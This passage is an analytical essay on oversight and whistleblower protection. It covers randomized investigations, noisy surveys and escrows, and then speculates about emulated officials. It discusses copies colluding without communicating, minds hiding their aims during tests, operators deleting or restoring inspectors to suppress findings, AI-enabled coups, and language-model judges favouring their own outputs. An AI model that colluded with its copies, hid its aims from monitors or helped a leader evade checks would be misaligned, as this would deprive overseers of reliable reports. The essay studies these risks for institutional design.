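This is awkward for IGs, whose offices make up for their lack of expertise by staying with one agency for years. Moving auditors every two years would make them harder to win over, but they would leave just as they had learned which databases the agency's own staff distrust. Congress exempted the Peace Corps IG's staff from the agency's five-year limit, choosing knowledge of the agency over distance from it. An office can get some of both by moving its auditors between programmes while keeping its files and a few long-serving specialists. A programme's new auditor may then notice problems that the previous one let pass.

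### Hiding a complaint among false alarms

Threatening an employee to keep quiet is often cheaper than paying for silence, because a manager has to pay every time but never has to carry out a threat that works.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies an overseer who depends on reports from someone the wrongdoer can punish. The wrongdoer doesn't see the reports, but he sees whether the overseer intervenes. If the overseer intervenes after every report and at no other time, the wrongdoer can infer from each intervention that someone has reported him. An overseer therefore stops receiving reports if his interventions depend too closely on them.

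The bridge engineer's manager tells her that he will have her dismissed if investigators ever come to the unit. If the IG investigates only after complaints, she is safe as long as she says nothing, and he never has to carry out the threat if fear keeps her quiet.

Suppose the IG also investigates 20% of the other units each year, chosen by lottery. The manager must then expect investigators about one year in five even if the engineer never complains. If they came after she had kept quiet, he would have to dismiss her to keep his threat credible, even though she had obeyed him. He would also have to find a replacement and perhaps defend himself against a claim of retaliation. Her silence also protects her less, since she could lose her job anyway.

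The lottery also makes it harder to guess who has complained. If complaints come from 5% of units, only about one investigation in five follows a complaint, so an investigated manager who assumed that his staff had reported him would be wrong about four times out of five.

This protection requires many investigations, nearly five for every complaint in the example. IGs already receive far more complaints than they can investigate, so they could not carry out extra full investigations just to hide which ones followed a complaint. A step that takes less work, such as a routine request for records, could serve the same purpose if the IG took it at random as well as after complaints.

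Ordinary inspections already give whistleblowers some cover, as long as the inspectors don't say why they came. The regulator that inspected Theranos removed this cover by telling the company that a complaint was one reason for the visit.

Deliberate noise also weakens the evidence against any one person, so an overseer has to choose how much to add. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest starting with mild consequences and making reports less revealing until people are willing to complain. The overseer can then increase the consequences while keeping the noise the same.

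### The garment workers' survey

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested the noise at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The company wanted to know how supervisors treated its workers. More than 90% of its managers were men, and most of the workers surveyed were women.

Interviewers phoned workers outside working hours, at a time when they could talk in private, and completed 2,245 interviews. They used separate lists of acts for threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment, and asked whether the worker's supervisor had done anything on each list to her against her will in the past year. She gave one yes or no answer for each list.

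The researchers randomly assigned workers to two groups. In one, the interviewer recorded each answer as given. In the other, the system kept every yes but changed a fifth of the noes to yes. The interviewers explained this to workers beforehand and told them that at least one in five answers would be recorded as a yes whatever people said. A worker whose supervisor saw her recorded yes could then say that the system had put it there.

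Researchers can still work out the overall rate even though the noise hides individual answers. If 26% of the recorded answers are yes, they subtract the 20 percentage points that the system would have produced had everyone said no. They then divide by 0.8, because the system leaves 80% of noes unchanged, and find that 7.5% of workers really said yes.

In an older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, the respondent adds the noise herself. She might secretly roll a die, say yes if it shows a one or a two, and otherwise answer truthfully. But a frightened worker can say no whatever the die shows, and if enough workers do this, a yes becomes incriminating again. Having the system add the noise avoids this problem because workers cannot remove it.

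The table shows the share of workers who reported each kind of treatment in the basic direct survey and the increase the researchers attribute to the noise.

| | Basic direct survey | Increase from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

In relative terms, reports of threats rose by 45%, of physical harassment by 290% and of sexual harassment by 271%. The last two figures are so large partly because only six or seven of the about 400 workers in the basic direct survey reported each of these kinds of harassment. The increases in percentage points are a better guide, and all three are unlikely to be due to chance.

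The researchers tried two other ways of making workers feel safe. Some interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies, and some did not ask for the name of the worker's team or supervisor. Neither change clearly increased reporting on its own.

It is less certain that workers spoke up because they understood the noise. The explanation also told them that the system made it "safe to report an issue", and that reassurance alone might have been enough. Two results suggest it wasn't. More than 90% of the workers who heard the explanation answered both comprehension questions correctly. All the workers also answered one further sensitive question directly, about supervisors who obstructed leave requests, and those who had heard the explanation were no more likely to say yes. Boudreau and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle the matter, and propose a test with the same reassuring words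 but only one forced yes in every hundred answers.

Nobody checked whether the reports were true. Workers had little reason to lie, because the company's executives received only totals and no supervisor faced any consequences. A worker who wanted her supervisor's job might behave differently if answering yes could make him lose it. The researchers found no consistent difference between workers with enough schooling for promotion and those without it, but that comparison cannot show what would happen if reports had consequences. So the experiment supports the first half of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's advice, that noise can persuade people to complain, but does not test the second half.

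Noise of this kind is also better for measuring a problem than for proving a case. At the rates in this survey, a recorded yes about sexual harassment had only about a 29% chance of being real. Such an answer could justify sending a supervisor to training or reviewing his work more closely, but not dismissing him.

### Holding complaints until they match

An escrow addresses a different fear, the fear of being the only one to complain. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes letting a person who has suffered or seen wrongdoing leave a complaint with a trusted intermediary. The intermediary keeps it secret until someone else complains about the same person, then sends both complaints to the authorities. A depositor could also ask the intermediary to wait for more than one matching complaint.

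Ayres and Unkovic developed the idea mainly for sexual harassment at universities, where the accused often replies by attacking the accuser's credibility. They suggest it could also help whistleblowers in companies and government. For someone deciding whether to report, an escrow lowers the chance of punishment. It also raises the chance of a correction, because two complaints are harder to dismiss than one.

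The secrecy also makes the second complaint better evidence. After a public accusation, later accusers may be copying the first or reinterpreting an old memory because of it. People who use an escrow do not know whether anyone has complained before them, so if two students separately describe the same unusual behaviour by a professor, the overseer has good reason to believe both.

The main drawback of an escrow is that it never releases a complaint if no one else files a matching one. Suppose three engineers have each noticed the copied bridge readings. If each has a 10% chance of reporting openly, the overseer has a 27% chance of hearing from at least one of them. If each has a 40% chance of using an escrow instead, she has a 35% chance of hearing from at least two. But if each had a 15% chance of reporting openly, she would have a 39% chance of hearing from at least one, and an escrow that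 replaced open reports would leave her worse off. If only one engineer had noticed the readings, the escrow would never release that engineer's complaint.

Ayres and Unkovic therefore want depositors to remain free to complain directly at any time. They expect escrows to be most useful where few people report openly and where several people are likely to know of the wrongdoing. An escrow is much better suited to complaints about a manager who mistreats one employee after another than to warnings about a bridge that may fall down next month.

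Boudreau and colleagues doubt that an escrow would have helped many of the garment workers. They estimate that only 8% of teams with at least one worker who reported sexual harassment had a second worker who did. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. They conclude that a rule requiring two complaints would miss most cases.

These estimates probably exaggerate how isolated the victims were, because they come from an average of about seven workers per team, while full teams averaged 53. If 7.7% of workers had been sexually harassed, as the survey with noise suggests, a team of 53 would have about four victims. Most teams had two supervisors, so many of those victims could have shared a harasser with someone this part of the survey left out. An escrow open to the whole team would find more matches than these percentages suggest, but only if the other victims were willing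 to use it.

Wrongdoers may also adapt to a rule that relies on several accusers. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) considers a person who has power over several others and faces severe punishment if convicted. Each additional victim makes conviction more likely, so someone who has already abused one person has a strong reason not to abuse the others.

A real victim then has reason to think she is the only one with an honest complaint. She fears retaliation if she accuses him alone, so she reports only if she expects others to accuse him too. Her decision depends more on what she expects others to do than on what happened to her. In the model, reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse becomes common.

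Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, find the same problem when a court adds up several accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence, without saying which. One remedy in their earlier paper is a lighter punishment, which gives an offender less reason to limit himself to one victim. The result is about offenders who calculate, and people who abuse others on impulse may not plan so carefully. Even so, the fact that accusers don't know each other is not enough reason to use the formula for independent reports. Their reports can still be linked through the accused, who decides which of them will have anything to report.

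Collusion among the accusers is harder for an escrow to prevent. Ayres and Unkovic claim that the secrecy rules out copied complaints only if the accusers have not been in touch. The intermediary can hide deposits from other depositors, but two colleagues can still agree on a story and each file it. With the earlier values of s and f, two independent complaints have a strength of 64, but a 50% chance that two complaints share a common cause reduces this to about 13. Requiring three complaints would leave more honest complaints unmatched, and the strength would still be about 13 if the chance of a common cause stayed the same.

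## Emulated officials with shared templates and loyalties

Unlike two colleagues, two copies of one person might not need to meet and agree on a story before filing matching complaints. They would start with the same memories and opinions, so each could guess what the other would say, or whether the other would say anything.

Nobody has staffed an office with whole brain emulations, so there are no records of how copies behave in one. The most detailed predictions come from an economist, an emulation researcher and a philosopher, who reason from economics, evolution and what people are like now. They disagree about how closely copies would cooperate, which matters a great deal to anyone hoping to learn something from the copies.

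### Clans, superorganisms and digital police

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulations, or "ems", have become cheap, and uses standard economics and other social science to predict how they would live. He calls all the copies of one original human a clan. Employers would copy the best workers most, so he expects about 1,000 clans to earn most of the wages. Ems would trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. To stay united, clans would keep their members from arguing or competing with each other.

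An overseer would have reason to worry about such trust. Hanson expects clan nepotism to be a bigger problem than family nepotism is today, and thinks it could make professional experts so unreliable that ems would depend on them less. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he notes that industrial societies had to suppress strong family clans before people would deal fairly with outsiders. For the same reason, he expects em firms and cities to avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

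Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, predicts much closer cooperation. He expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A firm could save a worker's state when she is most alert, run a copy of it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold. Most people would resist deletion, but members of a superorganism would accept it, so firms that employed them could outbid other firms.

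Some people might agree to live this way. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

A government could use the same technique to keep its officials loyal. It would test one emulation thoroughly, save it, and staff its whole bureaucracy, army and police with copies. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh one replaced it, so officials would have little time to develop doubts about the government, and any who did would soon be replaced. Shulman points out that such a state could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or permanent totalitarianism.

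In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values are expensive to maintain and don't guarantee cooperation. Copies adapt to their different tasks, and their values may change along with their skills. Replacing them all with one standard version would throw away what they had learned. He accepts that workers copied from one well-trained em would coordinate a bit better, but sees no reason to expect much more coordination on larger scales as a result.

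Hanson is probably right that running an economy takes more than shared values, but keeping quiet is much easier. Five copies of the same official who quarrel about how to repair a bridge could still all say nothing about a crack in it, because staying silent requires no action from any of them.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, builds on Shulman's idea but argues that the members of a superorganism need not be copies, as long as they are all fully committed to a common goal. He also describes how emulations might police each other. One design has a police agent for every two workers, a special police agent for every two police agents, and so on upwards. With 1,000 workers, the layers would have 500 members, 250, 125 and so on, so the police would never outnumber the workers. Each supervisor could record everything her subordinates said and did, test them with simulated offers to join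 a conspiracy, and pause or delete them.

Bostrom suggests that this structure might let a few humans control minds much cleverer than their own, though he admits that it sounds like a North Korean labour camp. Those few humans would learn a great deal from it, but a legislature or court outside the hierarchy would learn only what they chose to pass on, and their own conduct might be what it most needed to know about.

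### An inspector who knows what the expert knows

An inspector general's auditors may need years to learn an agency's subject. If the agency's experts were emulations, the inspector general could hire a copy of one, who would already know it. Suppose the chief engineer of a bridge agency is an emulation, and the inspector general hires a copy of her made yesterday. The copy understands metal fatigue as well as the chief engineer does, and she also knows which contractor cuts corners and where she would hide a mistake herself.

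On the day of the copying, the inspector has almost no expertise gap, but Congress still has one because it only receives a report. Hanson describes a method that might help if the overseer were also an emulation. The engineer and the overseer each put a copy of themselves into a "safe", a sealed environment that lets out only a single yes or no. The engineer's copy tells the overseer's copy everything, including secrets. The overseer learns from the answer whether she would agree with the engineer if she knew what the engineer knows.

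The safe deals with secrecy, but if the overseer knows no engineering, her copy won't either and will need time to learn. Hanson assumes that some emulations could run at 1,000 times human speed, which would let the copy study for a year in under nine hours. The overseer would have good reason to trust her own copy's answer, but a year shut in with a persuasive engineer might convince the copy of something false.

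An inspector copied from the official it checks would catch her random lapses more easily than the mistaken beliefs they share. Suppose a chief engineer overlooks one bad reading in ten because her attention wanders. If her copy rechecks the readings and its lapses are independent of hers, both will miss only one bad reading in 100. But if she wrongly believes that the agency's fatigue formula suits a certain steel, the copy believes it too. Both will miss that error every time, and adding more copies would not help.

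The timing of the copy also matters. If the operator copied the engineer after she had chosen the formula, the resulting inspector would remember choosing it and would be defending her own judgement. An inspector copied earlier would have less to defend, but she might well have made the same choice for the same reasons.

Copies should be better at noticing change. Bostrom imagines an organisation that wants to enhance its emulations but fears that this will corrupt them. It would alter a few and let a panel of unaltered peers study them before it altered the rest. If the panel found corruption, the altered few would receive no more enhancements and lose their say in important decisions. A copy of the engineer from before she joined the agency could do similar work. She remembers how she used to treat a doubtful reading, and would notice if her counterpart had started to accept such readings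 without checking them. She would be much less likely to notice a fault that both of them had inherited from the template.

### Testing a template before copying it

An overseer could find out in advance which emulated officials would report wrongdoing, whereas she can only guess with ordinary officials. Shulman proposes measuring emulations' loyalties by putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and by observing the software that runs them. The same methods could measure their readiness to report.

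Testers could also measure the chance of a common cause, which an overseer can rarely do with ordinary people. They might stage 100 different cases of wrongdoing and put five copies through each one separately. Suppose the copies report in 80% of the trials. If each copy decides independently, the chance that all five stay silent in a given case is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so the testers would probably never see it. If the copies always act together, all five will stay silent in about 20 of the 100 cases. If all five stay silent in 10 cases, that would suggest about an even chance that they act together in any given case.

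The testers would also learn which kinds of wrongdoing a template would fail to report. A template might report every theft but never report a friend, and an overseer who knew this could assign her copies to posts where that loyalty mattered less. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, a set of speculative notes on human clones, similarly lists knowledge of likely failure modes as a benefit of many people sharing the same genes.

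Copies may realise they are in a test and behave better than usual. Bostrom expects that minds of human ability could hide their aims while someone is watching, so he would ideally keep testing them for as long as they work. Hanson thinks their suspicion could be useful. In his scenario, ems agree to spend some time in simulations they cannot tell from reality, so an em in an unusual situation would suspect a simulation and be especially loyal and reliable.

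Serious wrongdoing often looks like routine work. The schedulers in Phoenix typed a date into a box, as they did all day. An official might report a suitcase of cash because it was obviously a test, then approve a page of copied readings without questioning it.

The testers also have to understand the work. Anyone can stage a bribe, but only someone who knows a lot about steel could write a fatigue formula with an error that an engineer ought to catch. An overseer without that knowledge could test whether a template reports simple dishonesty, but not whether the template would recognise and report a subtle technical danger.

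A bigger problem is that testers can select for whatever trait they want. An agency head who wanted a quiet staff could run the same 100 cases and choose the template who reported none of them. Leaders already choose officials they expect to be loyal, but they have to guess from evidence such as previous jobs, and they are sometimes wrong. Testing copies would make their predictions much more reliable.

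### How copies drift apart

Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. He thinks that because ems can take their clan for granted, most would identify more with their job, team and associates. A copy of the chief engineer who joined the IG's office might soon think of herself as an inspector, and after a few years might enjoy catching her counterpart out.

As she became more independent, however, she would lose some of the knowledge that made her useful. She would know about recent events at the agency only if someone had recorded them. The IG could replace her with a newer copy from the agency, who would know about those events but would also have absorbed the agency's attitudes. Human auditors who stay with one agency present the same dilemma. Copying makes it easier to change inspectors but doesn't remove the dilemma.

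Two copies' knowledge would probably diverge faster than their character. They could know quite different things within a week, but still have the same courage, vanity and idea of what counts as cheating many years later. Hanson expects most ems to have experienced 50 years or more of life, and people's moral character seldom changes much at that age. An overseer should therefore not assume that two copies judge independently just because they have worked in different buildings for a few years.

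Shulman's fresh copies would not drift at all. If a government replaced its officials every evening with copies saved last year, the officials would never become disillusioned, but their loyalty would depend partly on how little they knew. They would not notice that this year's readings repeat last year's unless they saw both sets on the same day.

### Same template, same employer, same cause

Copies won't necessarily act together, and they aren't the only officials who might, though people who discuss copies tend to assume otherwise. A shared employer or loyalty can create a common cause, just as a shared template can.

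| What the insiders share | Example | Why they might all stay silent | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A template | One copy works at the bridge agency and another inspects it | They have the same mistaken belief or the same sympathies | An inspector from another template |
| An employer | Five engineers from five templates work in one unit | One manager can threaten or reward all of them | An inspector whom that manager cannot dismiss |
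| A loyalty | Officials from many templates work at many agencies, all chosen by one leader | The truth would embarrass the leader | Someone else choosing some of the officials |

The last row follows from Bostrom's point that a superorganism depends on a common goal rather than a common origin. A government could draw its officials from 100 different people who had all passed the same loyalty test, and a committee that counted templates would be falsely reassured.

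Copies of one person might not be loyal to each other. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* gives Doris Finch, a web novel character who defects, as an example of how a clan could fail. If the template is selfish, each copy may put her own interests first, and an overseer could offer any one of them a reward for informing on the others.

The remedies also differ. Moving an inspector to another payroll protects her from the manager's threats, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief about steel. Hiring an inspector from a second template may correct the belief, but she can still be afraid of the manager.

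### Colluding without speaking

Conspirators usually have to communicate, so an investigator may find a message or a witness to a meeting. Bostrom warns that superintelligent agents might coordinate with little or no communication, because each could work out how the others would respond. Copies of one person might manage something similar with ordinary intelligence, because each could predict the others by asking what she would do herself.

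The chief engineer might find the copied readings and decide to protect the young colleague who copied them. She could be fairly sure that her duplicate in the IG's office, who also remembers hiring that colleague, would feel the same way when the file arrived. Both would then keep quiet without contacting each other.

Bostrom's simulated conspiracies would not catch two emulated officials who share a template and loyalties, because they never invite each other to do anything. The simulations should deter ordinary plotters, since accepting an invitation to join a plot would be foolish if nine out of ten were tests. To catch these two officials, testers would have to stage the wrongdoing itself and see whether they reported it.

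This ability could also give copies the courage to report. Many human whistleblowers fear being the only one to speak. A copy who decides to report can expect the other copies who have seen the same evidence to do so too, so their manager would face several complaints at once. An escrow tries to give people this reassurance, which copies might have from the start.

Whether copies encourage each other to speak or stay silent depends on their template. Either way, they are more likely to act together, so an overseer can infer less from their agreement.

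It isn't clear how well copies of the same person could predict each other. People are often wrong about what they themselves would do under pressure, and a copy's forecast of another copy would contain the same mistakes. Forecasts would also get worse as the copies diverged. An inspector who had spent a year interviewing the victims of a bridge collapse might well speak up when an engineer copied from the same person expected her to stay silent.

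### What silence proves

When several insiders could have seen wrongdoing and none reports any, an overseer may conclude that all is well. The formula for agreeing reports also works for silence if each probability of reporting is replaced by the probability of staying silent. With the same values as before, an insider stays silent 20% of the time when there is wrongdoing (1 − s) and 90% of the time when there is none (1 − f).

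One insider's silence multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. Silence from five independent insiders multiplies them by 0.2⁵/0.9⁵, or about 0.0005. In the table, the overseer starts by thinking wrongdoing is as likely as not, and then five insiders stay silent.

| Chance of a common cause | Silence multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by | Remaining chance of wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
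| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.13 | 12% |
| 100% | 0.22 | 18% |

Five or even a thousand insiders who always act together give the overseer no more reassurance than one. An 18% chance that something is wrong with a busy bridge is far too high.

Adding more copies can even make silence less reassuring. If there is an even chance that a common cause determines all their decisions, silence from five insiders multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by 0.13, but silence from twenty multiplies them by 0.20. Among twenty people who decided separately, someone would probably have raised a false alarm, so complete silence suggests that their decisions share a common cause.

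All of this assumes that the template would report most real wrongdoing. If someone chose her for her loyalty and she reports only 20% of wrongdoing, silence from all her copies multiplies the odds that wrongdoing occurred by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. The overseer's estimate then falls only slightly, from 50% to 47%.

### Inspectors from other templates

One insider from a second template can help the overseer more than any number of extra copies of the first. If she decides separately and is just as likely to report, her silence multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by another 0.22. This lowers the overseer's estimate of the chance of wrongdoing from 18%, after the copies' silence, to about 5%.

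But an outsider may not understand what she sees. Suppose she knows little about bridges and would notice and report only 30% of real wrongdoing, while still raising a false alarm 10% of the time. Her silence multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. It would take silence from about six independent inspectors like her to give as much reassurance as silence from one expert. A report from her multiplies the odds by 3, compared with 8 for a report from the expert.

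Emulation could make it cheaper to find inspectors who are both independent and expert. Hanson notes that employers could train one emulation and then copy it many times. Bostrom adds that copies of a single talented template could be trained as accountants, electrical engineers and other specialists, though an organisation might need more than one template if it wanted diverse talents as well as skills. An overseer could therefore choose someone with no connection to the bridge agency, pay for her to study metal fatigue for ten years, and put copies of her in every inspection office.

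Her teachers would matter as much as her template. If she learned the subject from the agency's manual and engineers, she might learn the flawed formula too. In a field like nuclear weapons design, she might have nobody else to learn from.

Shulman proposes joint inspection teams whose members don't trust each other. In his example, two rival states, each run by copies from its own superorganism, want to enforce a treaty on dangerous technology, and each team includes members from both. A program whose code anyone could read would protect the team from tampering, and both states could check what the team saw and heard. Messages would be short and public, to prevent hidden codes. Each member would also have an independent way to alert the outside world, so no member could block another's warning.

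A similar team at the bridge agency might pair a copy of the chief engineer with an outsider. The engineer's copy would explain the records, and the outsider would ask why nobody had tested the formula on that steel. False alarms would become more common, because either of them could raise one. If each independently raised a false alarm in 10% of the cases where nothing was wrong, the overseer would receive at least one in 19% of those cases.

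The proposal relies on the rivalry between the two states, each of which wants to catch the other cheating. Two inspectors inside one government may have different templates but both owe their jobs to the same President. They would then lack that rivalry and could share a reason to overlook wrongdoing.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers cannot test emulated people yet, but they have tested language models, which organisations also copy and use to check other models' work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies made them.

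Models can also be biased towards their own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models could often recognise text they had written, and that those better at recognising it favoured it more strongly. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

These studies tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, and their results may not apply to emulated people. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, whereas different templates would have lived separate lives, so the templates' errors might overlap less. Copies of one person would start out more alike than two companies' models, and would then keep learning from their work, unlike the models in these studies. A model that prefers its own summary also isn't hiding anything, so the studies are some evidence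 that copies would share blind spots but little evidence about whether they would protect each other.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

A leader who wants to break the law usually needs help, and some of the people he asks may refuse or tell someone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing his staff with loyal AI systems would remove this obstacle. AI systems would hold the jobs in which whistleblowers now learn of wrongdoing, so he would not need to silence them.

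Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers how someone might design an institution that stays committed to a fixed set of values. One difficulty is that tasks can only be delegated to humans today, and humans often have goals of their own. Those separate goals help an overseer. The intelligence officer who reported President Trump's call to Ukraine had learned about it from colleagues, so the complaint depended on several people being uneasy enough to talk. If copies of one devoted aide had held all of those colleagues' jobs, the officer might never have heard of the call.

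Emulated officials might still be a better check than loyal AI, because each would have a human conscience. The testers cannot simulate every order a leader might give. If he gave one that the template found morally unacceptable, all her copies might refuse at once. A government can dismiss two or three objectors and carry on, but it would struggle to work without its entire staff, at least until it found a template willing to comply.

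An overseer could also insist that some ordinary humans keep their jobs alongside the emulations. One human who decided independently of the copies and was as likely to report as they were would be as valuable as the inspector from a second template. But a department running at 1,000 times human speed would do nearly three years' work every day, and she could read only a tiny part of it. If she noticed and reported only 10% of real wrongdoing, and also raised false alarms in 10% of the cases where there was none, the overseer would learn nothing from her silence.

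## Protecting emulated inspectors and whistleblowers

A human inspector who loses her job still remembers what she learned in it. Paul Martin lost his post at USAID the day after he warned about unspent aid, but he still knew what his office had found. An emulated inspector's memory would be stored on a computer, and whoever operated that computer could take it away along with her job.

The philosopher Anders Sandberg warned in 2014 that anyone with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states, or copy her without her noticing (quoted in Chomanski 2022, *Sims and Vulnerability*). Chomanski compares emulations to very small children, except that an emulation might have an adult's mind and stay dependent for as long as she existed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that people could imprison, manipulate or murder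 digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside seeing it. They suggest that such minds may need something like child protection services.

### What an operator can do to an insider

Pausing or deleting an emulated inspector is the closest equivalent to dismissing her. When a President dismisses an inspector general (IG), the public usually finds out. A paused emulation stops answering, and people outside may assume she is busy. If the operator keeps her saved state, he can restore her later without the memories she formed after the last save. Sandberg calls such losses "partial deaths" in the Live Science interview *Uploading the Mind*.

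Restoring an earlier copy has no human counterpart. Suppose an emulated bridge engineer finds the copied readings at three o'clock. The operator deletes her, removes the readings from her files and starts the copy he saved at noon. If an overseer asks whether she has seen anything wrong, she will honestly say no. Shulman points out that some people would find this no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. They may be right about the harm to her, but restoring the copy also keeps the overseer from learning what she found.

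An operator might also edit her so that copied readings no longer bothered her. A bribe or a threat can have the same effect on a person, but that person knows about it and may change her mind. Editing will probably be the last of these methods to become practical, because it requires an understanding of how the brain produces a particular attitude, while restoring an earlier copy requires only a saved file. Hanson expects that even when emulations are common, people will be able to make only a limited set of useful changes to them.

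Running an emulated inspector more slowly is like cutting her staff, because the office would do more work than she could check. The operator could easily blame the slowdown on a shortage of computers. Gizmodo, reporting on Sandberg's ideas, asks whether an emulation should have a right to live in real time so that she can deal with people outside. An inspector would also need to keep up with the office she inspects.

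Finally, an operator could secretly replace an inspector with a more compliant copy. A President who installs a friendly acting IG does something similar publicly. For example, the operator could run 100 copies of the existing inspector through the same audit and keep the one who found the fewest problems. She would have the inspector's name, voice and memories. An identity check would confirm which template she came from but not which copy she was.

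Deletion might frighten emulations less than dismissal frightens people. Hanson expects most emulations to see ending a short-lived copy as forgetting something rather than dying. An emulation who felt this way would have less to lose by reporting. Bostrom and Shulman observe that the threat of personal punishment may not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, and a manager's threats would fail for the same reason. But a manager doesn't need to frighten an official if he can delete her before her message is sent.

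### Why anonymity may fail

A manager who holds saved copies of his staff could run them to find out who complained, whereas a manager of human staff has to guess or ask.

Anyone who has an emulated official's saved state and a complete record of everything that reached her afterwards, including any random numbers the emulation used, can replay her day exactly, including the moment she wrote to the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping this kind of record for advanced AI systems so that people can reconstruct them later, for the systems' own benefit. The same record would reveal everything a whistleblower did during the period it covers.

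Without that record, he can only make a forecast. He runs a copy of each official saved yesterday, shows her the evidence and sees whether she reports it. *Secure homes for digital people*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a more aggressive version, in which an attacker exposes one saved copy to a billion different inputs until she responds as he wants. She remembers none of the failed attempts, so she never learns to be wary, whereas a human suspect questioned a second time has had time to think.

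A forecast can show which officials are likely to report, but it can't identify the one who did. Suppose an office has ten copies of one template, which reports in 80% of trial runs, and ten copies of another, which reports in 10%. If all 20 officials saw the evidence, and the person who complained is equally likely to be any of those willing to, there is an 89% chance that she is a copy of the first template, but only about a 9% chance that she is any particular one of those ten copies. Her fellow copies give her some cover, although a manager might restore all ten from yesterday's files, which would be much easier than dismissing ten people.

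The manager could also run the test before anything went wrong and send the awkward files only to officials whose copies had kept quiet. Nobody would then file a complaint for the overseer to investigate, so the manager would have no one to punish.

The methods that protect human informants would do little to protect emulated ones. Adding noise to the garment workers' survey answers protected them only because their supervisors never heard the original answers, but a manager with a copy of an emulated worker could ask the copy the same question. Random investigations would not hide a complaint either if the manager could ask the copies who would complain.

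An honest overseer could use the same technique. In *Rules*, a chapter of his book on emulations, Hanson suggests that courts could use a copy saved just before an event to work out what someone knew and intended. Copies of the FBI agents saved during the Carter Page case might have remembered what the agents later said they had forgotten. So saved copies can expose either an official who is hiding something or a whistleblower, depending on who controls them.

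### Computers the agency does not control

The most direct protection is to run an inspector on computers that the inspected agency cannot control. Sandberg proposes giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any computer that could run a digital mind, including privately owned ones. Neither proposal was designed for inspectors. Having a separate body run the computers, such as an audit office that answers to the legislature, is an extrapolation from human institutions, which already give IGs their own lawyers and investigators.

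The audit office would need enough computing power to run the inspector as fast as the agency and a direct connection to the agency's records. It would also need money that the agency's leaders could not withhold, because an emulated inspector would stop running if its host ran out of money.

Chomanski's more basic objection is that ordinary people would run the body protecting emulations, even though society would create that body because it could not trust ordinary people with so much power over them. He suggests letting emulations choose among competing protection agencies and leave any that treated them badly. This might suit an emulation with a private income, but an inspector who knew state secrets could not switch freely between agencies, and a paused inspector could not leave one.

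Another of Chomanski's suggestions, made for emulated animals, could be more useful. Because the animals cannot complain for themselves, he would let other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, as whistleblowers do under the False Claims Act. A deleted official cannot complain either, so a similar right to sue would give outsiders a reason to look for her. Chomanski acknowledges that it would also give them a financial interest in the abuse.

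Cryptography might reduce the need to trust the operator. In Christiano's scheme, the emulation runs in encrypted form, so the operator cannot read or edit her. A small tamper-resistant chip numbers and signs each new input, and she does not proceed without the right signature. Suppose she has received 500 inputs and the operator restores the copy from input 400. To give that copy a different experience, he needs the chip to sign a new input 401, but the chip will now sign only input 501. He can only replay the original inputs, and the encryption prevents him from seeing her thoughts as he does so.

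Encryption would stop the operator from editing her, restoring her to an earlier point or secretly interrogating her copies, but not from switching her off. It also would not protect copies made beforehand, so an agency that kept her original scan could still experiment on it. At present, the strongest form of encryption would slow the computation by a factor of about ten billion, so one second of thought would take more than 300 years. Christiano thinks a mixture of methods might eventually cut the slowdown to a factor of two, but would not be surprised if it stayed at 10,000.

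The chip also has to be secure. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, a blog post, notes that attackers have broken many kinds of secure hardware, and recommends open designs from several manufacturers with independent inspection. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that publishing the emulation software would probably make emulation safer if people can secure the computers, but might make it more dangerous if they cannot.

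Encryption that hides a whistleblower from her manager would also keep inspectors from detecting a corrupt manager. Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector who has full access, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards her memories of the inspection. Anyone could read her source code. Hanson's police copies work in much the same way, and Shulman proposes regularly restoring treaty inspectors to saved states so that they could not reveal military secrets to their own countries.

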